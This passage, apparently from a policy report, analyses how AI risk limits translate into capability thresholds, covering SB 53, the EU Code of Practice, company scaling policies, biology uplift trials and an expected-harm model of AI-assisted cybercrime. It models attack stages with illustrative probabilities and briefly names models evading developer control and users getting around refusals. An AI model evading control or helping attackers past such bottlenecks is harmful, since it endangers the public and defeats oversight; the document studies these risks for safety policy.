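Both models fall well below the usual limit on individual risk, but only one meets a limit on societal risk. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and divides that probability by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended to 100,000 deaths, the rule would allow a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, so the attack is a billion times too likely. A rule that gave every expected death equal weight would divide by ten at each step, and would allow a probability of 1 in a billion for 100,000 deaths.

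The steeper rule is reasonable if a very large disaster does damage that a death count leaves out, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or bringing down a government. The objection is that a death caused by bad advice matters just as much as a death in a disaster, and that money spent on preventing an improbable attack could have saved more people elsewhere. A regulator has to take a position on this before it can use an estimate of expected harm to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

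The average also doesn't show how wrong the estimates may be. Ten years of records would show whether bad advice was killing ten people a year or a hundred, but they would reveal little about whether the estimated chance of an attack was too low. Even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the estimate, a decade without an attack would still be 99% likely.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

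Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, but they think risk thresholds could also trigger action directly. If the estimated risk of a release exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, even if the model had not reached any capability threshold. This would provide a second check in case the capability threshold was in the wrong place or had become outdated.

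Neither use is meant to be automatic. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This discretion is sensible for a conscientious company, but it would be a large loophole in a law, since a company with a valuable model can nearly always cite benefits and uncertainty.

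Koessler and colleagues favor starting with risk mainly because society cares about harm, and a threshold set without regard to harm may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Measuring different dangers in a common unit, such as deaths, also makes them comparable. A company that derives its cyber and biological thresholds from the same limit on deaths is less likely to guard heavily against one danger while neglecting the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could achieve this without a limit, but a limit makes the estimates harder to ignore. Regulators who limit the risk can also leave companies to find the best safeguards, instead of prescribing ones that may soon be obsolete.

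One objection is that AI models are like electricity, because nobody can foresee all their uses or fairly hold the supplier responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can limit which harms count, perhaps to single large events where no other developer stands between the model and the harm. Another objection is that choosing a number means deciding how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. It does, but companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

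The effect on incentives is harder to judge. Companies are tempted to decide that a risk is acceptable after they have built the model that poses it. A limit set in advance prevents this, but it also gives them a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own. They would need to be involved anyway, because the estimates depend on both companies' knowledge of what their models can do and governments' intelligence about who might misuse them.

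### Estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

The recommendation depends most on people being able to estimate risk well enough to guide a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how well they can do this for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

Researchers usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Insurers, for example, can test a model of flood risk against records of floods. Models of AI catastrophes are harder to check this way because the catastrophes have not happened, there are few good records of near misses, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Researchers can check some parts of a risk model, for example by running trials of how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the results with the risk model's assumptions.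 But the risk model can still combine well-tested parts wrongly.

Most current risk models assume that each step in an attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 100,000. If they all succeed or fail together, it succeeds 1 time in 10. The first risk is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the second is a hundred times over it. Tests of the individual steps would not show which estimate is right.

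The estimates also tend to be incomplete. Analysts can work through only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous if the bound is above the limit, but it can't show that the model is safe. More detail doesn't necessarily help, because a complicated risk model built on poor data may look precise but be very sensitive to its assumptions.

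In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Raman, Madkour and colleagues also warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. They still want developers and governments to set thresholds now, and to aim for "good, not perfect" ones. Their proposals include comparing a model's effect with a suitable base case, mapping the probability of each outcome against its severity, adding qualitative assessments, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in both the estimates and the safeguards. They also want a range of people from outside the company to help set the thresholds.

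Their definition of intolerable risk is broader than most companies'. It includes attacks and accidents, but also inequality, severe harm to human rights, and unwelcome changes to a society's values. A draft from November 2024 covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. The wider definition includes harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination by automated systems, which a search for single disasters would miss. This definition is also harder to turn into a capability threshold, because the damage depends less on what a model can do than on how many institutions rely on it and how carefully they use it.

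The further apart two capability levels are in expected harm, the less accurate the estimates need to be. Suppose analysts estimate that a model that helps trained scientists would add between 1 and 100 expected deaths a year, and that a model that can guide novices would add between 1,000 and 100,000. Although each range spans a factor of 100, a regulator who will accept 300 deaths a year can be confident that the threshold belongs between the two levels. A regulator who will accept only 50 can't tell whether even the less capable model is safe enough, and has to decide how cautious to be.

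Regulators can use rough risk estimates to identify badly misplaced thresholds and to choose between safeguards, since the same safeguard may reduce harm most even in risk models that give different estimates of the amount of harm. Rough estimates can't yet justify a fine distinction between two AI models of similar ability. If an estimate may be ten times too low, a regulator can add a margin of safety by setting the threshold at the capability where the estimated risk is a tenth of the limit, though this will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

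### Catastrophic risk in California law

The State of California's SB 53 (2025) puts numbers on severity. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

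- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition does not specify a tolerable probability of harm. Only the words "foreseeable" and "material" indicate how likely the harm has to be, and one company could take "material" to mean 1 in 100 while another took it to mean 1 in a million. The wording on developers' own thresholds, for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", also refers to what is possible without specifying a probability. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it does not require those frameworks to keep the risk below any particular level.

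In the earlier example, the terrorist attack could count as a catastrophic risk if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon, but the bad medical advice could not, even after it had killed 1,000 people, because the definition covers only single incidents. On a plain reading, the condition about human oversight excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model at every stage, however many people the attack kills, unless the model also evades someone's control.

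SB 53 also partly separates added risk from absolute risk. It excludes the risk from information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore excludes the risk from a recipe in a public textbook, but not from one available only through a rival's chatbot.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules come closer to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They can use numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or a label such as "moderate".

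Providers must then define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add other measures to a tier, such as risk estimates and the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). Providers may replace tiers with other acceptance criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one the Code specifies.

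The provider must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users might get around. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. Before a release, it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

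The Code leaves providers to choose how much risk is acceptable, as CSET notes. A provider must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it can update the framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. It must therefore disclose any loosening of its risk criteria, but the Code has no rule against loosening them. So CSET goes somewhat too far in arguing that defining the criteria beforehand stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

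This also limits how the AI Office can use the justifications it receives. It can check whether a model has reached a tier and whether the tests were sound, but it can't easily show that a tier is too lenient when the provider has never given a figure for the risk it considers acceptable. The Commission could fix much of this without choosing the figure itself, by requiring each provider to state the highest probability and severity of harm it believes its tiers allow.

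## Which capabilities are dangerous

After setting a limit on risk, a regulator still has to identify which of a model's abilities could push the risk over it. A model that can pass a university biology exam can provide information useful to a terrorist, but much of that information is also available in a library. To find the abilities that need a threshold, analysts start from a harm and work backwards to the abilities that could help cause it.

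Regulators can start by naming an actor and a harm, for example a few people with undergraduate science degrees who want to start an epidemic. Next they list the stages between the intention and the harm, and estimate how likely the actor is to get through each one. The stage that most reduces the overall chance of success is the bottleneck. If a model could get the actor past it, that ability is a candidate for a threshold.

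Whether a capability is dangerous can depend on who is using it. A model that explains published methods adds little to a state weapons programme, which already employs specialists, but it may provide what a graduate with no laboratory experience lacks. However, beginners are worse at noticing when a model is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes errors of scale and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

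### An attack in four stages

Suppose an attack requires a workable plan, the right materials, a detailed procedure and the skill to carry it out. If the chances of success at these stages are 50%, 20%, 50% and 20% (all invented figures), the whole attempt has a 1% chance of success (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01).

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid even if the stages are related, provided that each figure is the chance of completing that stage for people who have already completed the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues define the figures for the stages of a cyberattack this way. Analysts who measure each stage separately and multiply the results are making the independence assumption that Jackson and colleagues criticised.

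The bottlenecks are the steps with the lowest chance of success, which may not be the steps where the most attempts fail. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts, 500 fail for lack of a plan, 400 for lack of materials, 50 for lack of a procedure and 40 in the hands-on work, leaving 10 successes. Planning stops the most attempts only because it comes first. Giving everyone a good plan would double the successes to 20, while giving everyone the materials would raise them to 50, because 80% of the attempts that reach that step fail there. The hands-on work has the same failure rate, so it is also a bottleneck.

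Suppose a model is very good at explaining things. It raises the chance of a workable plan to 0.9 and of a good procedure to 0.8, but it can't obtain materials or do lab work.

| Stage | Without model | With model | With model and a second source of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Procedure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hands-on work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
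| Whole attack | 1% | 2.9% | 8.6% |

The chance of success rises to 2.9%. Even a model that made the plan and the procedure certain would bring it only to 4%, because the two physical stages would still stop 96% of attempts. A model can therefore go from mediocre to excellent on tests of biological knowledge while the danger from this route grows fairly little. (Nearly tripling the chance of an epidemic is not a small matter, of course.)

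A hard stage is less reassuring if there is a way round it. The last column assumes that the model suggests a second source of materials, which works half the time. Both sources fail 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the time, so the chance of getting materials triples to 0.6, and so does the chance of the whole attack, even though the model did nothing physical. An analyst who considers only one route will wrongly conclude that a difficult stage blocks the attack. Anterola and colleagues use the same calculation for cyberattackers who can get into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

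Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Someone who can try the hands-on stage five times, with an independent 20% chance each time, will succeed at least once 67% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because people who don't know what went wrong repeat their mistakes, but they may be able to use a model to find the error. Checks by companies that make DNA to order could lower the chance of success.

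### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still in force in early December. The OpenAI wording below comes from the April 2025 version of its framework, and the Google DeepMind wording from the September 2025 version of its own. Anterola and colleagues were still comparing those versions in July 2026.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
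|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a new weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need |
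| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model complete the whole process itself |

The first two thresholds look almost identical, but Anthropic's includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. On a plain reading, a model that could guide a novice through production but not deployment would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Anthropic's.

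Anthropic uses the word "significantly" and OpenAI uses "meaningful", but neither company says how much help is enough. In the four-stage example, the model clearly gives significant help with planning, yet 97% of attempts still fail. Readers who judge the model by the help it gives will say it has crossed the threshold, but those who judge it by the outcome may disagree. Google DeepMind's wording removes this ambiguity by making the outcome the test.

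A loosely worded threshold can cover too many models, as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows. In April 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. While assessing its Claude Mythos Preview model that month, Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, the threshold already covered many models, since they made such people more productive in general. Anthropic said it would probably revise the text, and did so on 26 May.

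The threshold now applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Footnotes give the examples of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide, and a comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. A model must now be more capable to meet the threshold, but the catastrophe it could help cause can be smaller, since one comparable to COVID-19 is now enough.

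The new threshold is better drafted because it names the bottleneck, which testers can look for. But Anthropic changed the threshold a month after admitting that its models arguably met the old one. It announced its intention and gave a sensible reason. A less scrupulous company could make a similar change for worse reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

### Novices in a laboratory

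An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model removes a bottleneck. Researchers give one group of people a model, give a comparison group only the usual tools, and see how much more the first group achieves. Companies had published very few such trials by mid-2025. Of the seven covered by Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one. Its trial tested only planning. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed.

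*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results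 did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). This result shows no sign of uplift, but it isn't strong evidence against uplift because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with models did get further before failing, with a larger share of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

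The results for individual tasks suggest that experts had misjudged the bottleneck. Growing living cells was easier for beginners than expected, even though it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. In the internet group, 55.3% managed it, compared with 68.8% of the group with models, who did it about six days sooner on average. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right components, which models should have been able to help with, but they often recommended the wrong ones.

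Bad advice was part of what held the novices back in this trial. The trial therefore does not fit the four-stage example very well, in which the model supplies the knowledge and the physical work stays hard. Later models may give better advice, so the 2025 result does not establish a lasting limit.

Much of the route to a weapon was also outside the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into a single project. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined group with more practice and more than eight weeks might do better. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. (One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which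 had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

Trials on a computer are cheaper and can cover more subjects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Such studies can show whether a model helps beginners with problems that normally need an expert. They cover the plan and the procedure in the four-stage example, but not the materials or the hands-on work.

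### Trained biologists and the missing specialist

The lower thresholds concern how much a model helps novices, and the higher ones how much it helps people who already have scientific training.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six others, who had only the internet, wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group.

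The groups were small, and people using a still earlier model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in a separate trial that gave them four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours. More importantly, nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and even the best had two critical failures. Since each failure is fatal, a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 does not by itself make success more likely. Relying on this is risky because the last few failures may disappear quickly, and the chance of success would then rise much faster than the earlier scores suggested. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to complete the hands-on stage, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

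An exercise with Mythos 5.1 came closer to the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using AI models and asked the teams to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

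The exercise's result looks much like a model substituting for scarce specialists, which is what the threshold describes. But Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold because it has few original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Both findings can be true, since designing a defence on paper requires less than designing, testing and deploying a weapon. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. This suggests the model helped, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

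MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the decision relies heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. This disagreement supports the objection, because with a panel that small, a different choice of experts could have produced a different finding.

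### "Difficult to say"

Anthropic still does not know whether its models cross the lower threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

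Anthropic has remained unsure whether its newer models cross its thresholds. Expert testers gave Mythos Preview a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which Anthropic had decided in advance would be a meaningful sign of the lower capability, but the company still found it "hard to be confident" that the model was over the threshold. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold, and called its decision on the higher one "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 says in its summary that the model has the lower capability, but later says that this is "difficult to say with full confidence".

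The doubt has done little to weaken Anthropic's own precautions, because the company applies the safeguards anyway. It matters more for other companies and governments because, as Anthropic pointed out in February, a company that is unsure about its own models can't make a strong case for others to act. A law that required safeguards only after someone had shown that a model was above the threshold would have the same problem, since the best-funded attempt to show this has so far produced only the answer "difficult to say". A more workable rule would require safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. That would cover some harmless models, but for a threshold like this one it is roughly what Anthropic already does voluntarily.

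### How risks enter and leave company policies

Companies also revise which dangers they set thresholds for. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the risk is measurable and new, and the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. In that revision, it stopped tracking persuasion, one of its original categories. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagree about what a safety framework is for.

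The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most questionable of OpenAI's criteria. A threshold that nobody can test is not much use, but the biological case shows that a capability can be worrying because tests can no longer determine whether it is dangerous. A company would therefore miss some serious risks if it excluded every one it couldn't measure well.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has since narrowed its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons.

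The most disputed change concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed them as a possible serious risk, but said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without settling either, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic therefore abandoned a plan to set a cyber threshold rather than repealing an existing one. None of the four later versions has restored the category. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

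The policy deals only with the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and cyberattacks may not be severe enough by themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands that argument but finds the exclusion odd, and thinks the company has to deal with cyber risk in practice. The bottleneck method gives a reason to agree with him, because most cyberattacks have no physical stage that would limit a model's usefulness. If a model raised all four chances in the earlier example to 0.8, the attack would succeed 41% of the time instead of 1%. One cyberattack would usually do far less harm than an epidemic, but a model that can help with every stage needs closer monitoring than one that can help with only half of them.

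In practice, Anthropic does monitor cyber capabilities. According to its September system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company has released. The generally available version blocks many risky requests, and only vetted users can access the other directly. But Anthropic could reverse these choices without breaking its scaling policy. Six months after Anthropic dropped the cyber category, OpenAI, which had kept its cyber thresholds, delayed Astra because of the same danger.

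The law limits which risks a company can leave out. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks, and the EU's Code of Practice names cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic deals with such requirements in a separate compliance framework, so its September system card mentions a threshold for harmful manipulation that is not in its scaling policy. Without its safeguards, the model scored within the range for that threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being manipulated were simulated.

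## Calculating a threshold from expected harm

A regulator who has set a limit on risk and identified a dangerous capability still has to connect the two. Anterola and colleagues make the most explicit attempt so far. They estimate the annual cost of the cybercrime a model would add, then calculate how far its developer would have to restrict access to keep that cost under $1 billion. They present the numbers as illustrative rather than as a forecast, but they publish every input, so anyone can check which ones matter.

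### The equations

The calculation divides cybercrime into pathways, which are kinds of attack such as phishing or ransomware. For each pathway j, the expected harm in a year is again the number of attempts (N) times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) times the average harm per success in dollars (h):

Eⱼ = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

The harm a model adds is the difference it makes on each pathway, summed over all of them (Σ means "the sum of"):

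added harm = Σ (Eⱼ with AI − Eⱼ without AI)

A last equation adjusts for release conditions:

added harm under release condition r = sᵣ × added harm under public access

Here sᵣ is the exposure multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers.

The basic structure comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which also splits risk into frequency, probability and harm. For the actual numbers, Anterola and colleagues simplify further. They hold the harm per success fixed and count only the attempts that people would not have made without AI:

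added harm on one pathway = q × N₀ × P(AI) × h

N₀ is the yearly number of attempts without AI, q is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of N₀, and P(AI) is the chance that one of those extra attempts succeeds.

Social factors affect q, P(AI) and the exposure multiplier. The number of people willing to attack with AI affects q, the targets' defences affect P(AI), and the exposure multiplier depends on who can get access and whether the developer notices misuse. Testing the model can help estimate only P(AI), and in the cyber calculation it does so for only two of the ten pathways.

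### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

The calculation starts with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced it by reviewing 27 earlier estimates and combining surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for security spending. The FBI's figure for 2024, $16.6 billion, is far lower because it covers only losses people reported to it.

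Anterola and colleagues spread the $500 billion over ten pathways, then estimated what public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. They set the success rate of the 5,000 extra attempts at 60%, because Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. That gives 3,000 successes at $4 million each, or $12 billion a year.

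The ten pathways fall into five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states. The last column of the table applies the multipliers for trusted access, under which only vetted customers can use the model.

| Typical attacks in each tier | Harm without AI | Added under public access | Multiplier for trusted access | Added under trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
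| Business email scams, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| Attacks on infrastructure and national systems | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.09 | $1 million |
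| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

The top two tiers add very little because Anterola and colleagues assumed that newcomers who use AI to attempt such difficult attacks would nearly always fail.

### How much access is too much

To find the exposure that would keep added harm to $1 billion a year, they divide the limit by the harm under public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

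The developer's restrictions would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm that public access would add. A limit of $500 million would halve the permitted exposure to about 0.7%.

Only two of the release conditions meet the $1 billion limit. Trusted access would add $0.32 billion a year in expected harm, and keeping the model inside the company would add less than $0.01 billion. Downloadable weights, with a multiplier of 2, would add $135.8 billion. Filtering dangerous requests from the public would bring the total down only to $39.3 billion.

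The multiplier for each pathway has five parts:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who can get access, C is how much of the model's ability they can use, T is how much work they can get through, D is the chance that the developer fails to detect them, and L is leakage by other routes, such as theft of the weights. Suppose a company admits 10% of attackers, leaves the model's abilities intact, halves the work they can do and misses 20% of misuse. The product is 0.01. If leakage is also 0.01, the multiplier is 0.02, which is above the 1.5% target. Catching half of the misuse it now misses would reduce the multiplier only to 0.015, since better monitoring of customers does nothing about stolen weights. (These figures are invented.)

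Trusted access works less well against skilled attackers mainly because they are more likely to get access. Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1% of low-skilled criminals would pass identity checks, but that nearly all state attackers could pose as legitimate customers.

Nobody has measured these multipliers. Under the assumed values, trusted access passes, but it would fail if the true multipliers were a little more than three times as high. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, using evidence such as how often false identities pass and how often users get around refusals. This is a good use of the calculation, because a company's promise of "trusted access" means very little until someone measures whom the restrictions keep out.

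### What defenders gain

The $67.9 billion does not account for the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by assuming that defensive AI cancels part of the harm added in the two lowest tiers, where they believe it is most mature. The last column below shows the result of the same division for each total.

| Share of added harm cancelled in the two lowest tiers | Total added harm | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
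|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| 25% | $55.5 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| 75% | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |
| 100% | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |

Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from common attacks, the attacks on large companies would keep the total far above $1 billion.

The test counts defensive AI only as cancelling new crime, but better spam filters and faster repairs would also stop attacks that criminals already make without AI. If defensive AI reduced the original $500 billion by 14%, it would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Whether public access does more harm than good overall therefore depends on how much existing crime defensive AI would prevent, which the calculation sets to zero.

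Anterola and colleagues call their total an upper bound because it leaves out defence, but it also leaves out some of the harm, so it isn't quite an upper bound. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing attackers could use the model too. If existing attackers in the three lowest tiers reached the same rates, they would add $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. The number of extra attempts may also be too low, because the calculation ties it to the present number of attacks, and AI agents working by themselves could let one criminal launch far more.

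### How well the result holds up

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the figures for the extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the multipliers themselves. They also fitted the ten pathways to the $500 billion total, so raising the harm assigned to one pathway means lowering it for another. Their finding that common attacks account for 73% of the added harm therefore results from how they divided the total. The pathways also overlap. Criminals use passwords stolen by phishing to launch ransomware attacks, so treating the two as separate may misstate the total.

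The success rate for attacks on large companies is particularly doubtful. The simulated network gives 60%, while multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a ransomware attack, taken from an earlier expert study, gives 8.4%. Using the lower rate reduces the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues don't resolve this sevenfold difference. One rate comes from a simulation and the other from a study of ransomware against small firms, so neither measures real attacks on large companies.

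The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to property damage in a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Only the two kinds of attack in the top tier cause more than $1 billion in harm per success on average. On the paper's figures, AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of those kinds a year, or about one every 380 years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference for annual harm. A regulator could reasonably adopt $1 billion as an annual limit, but would have to justify it without relying on SB 53.

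Their only strong claim is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds across the whole range of baselines, with added harm of $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Even with the smallest baseline, it would still hold if all the added harm in the two lowest tiers were cancelled.

The conclusion is robust partly because a model exceeds the $1 billion limit if it increases the $500 billion in harm from cybercrime by more than 0.2%, before counting any benefit to defenders. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because most of the assumed harm doesn't depend on that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, would add $55.9 billion. All three models exceed the limit by a factor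 of about 50 or more, so it can't help a regulator tell them apart. Anterola and colleagues also propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks, based on whether a model can complete the simulated attack, but they justify it separately from the dollar figures.

A regulator can still derive a capability threshold from the equations by applying them to one kind of harm at a time. Under public access, the added harm from attacks on large companies is $30 billion multiplied by the success rate, so a limit of $1 billion on those attacks alone would put the threshold at a success rate of about 3.3%. Under trusted access, even a model that always succeeded would add only $270 million, so that kind of release would need no threshold. The percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but the method shows why one capability can need different thresholds for different kinds of release.

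### Why biology has no number

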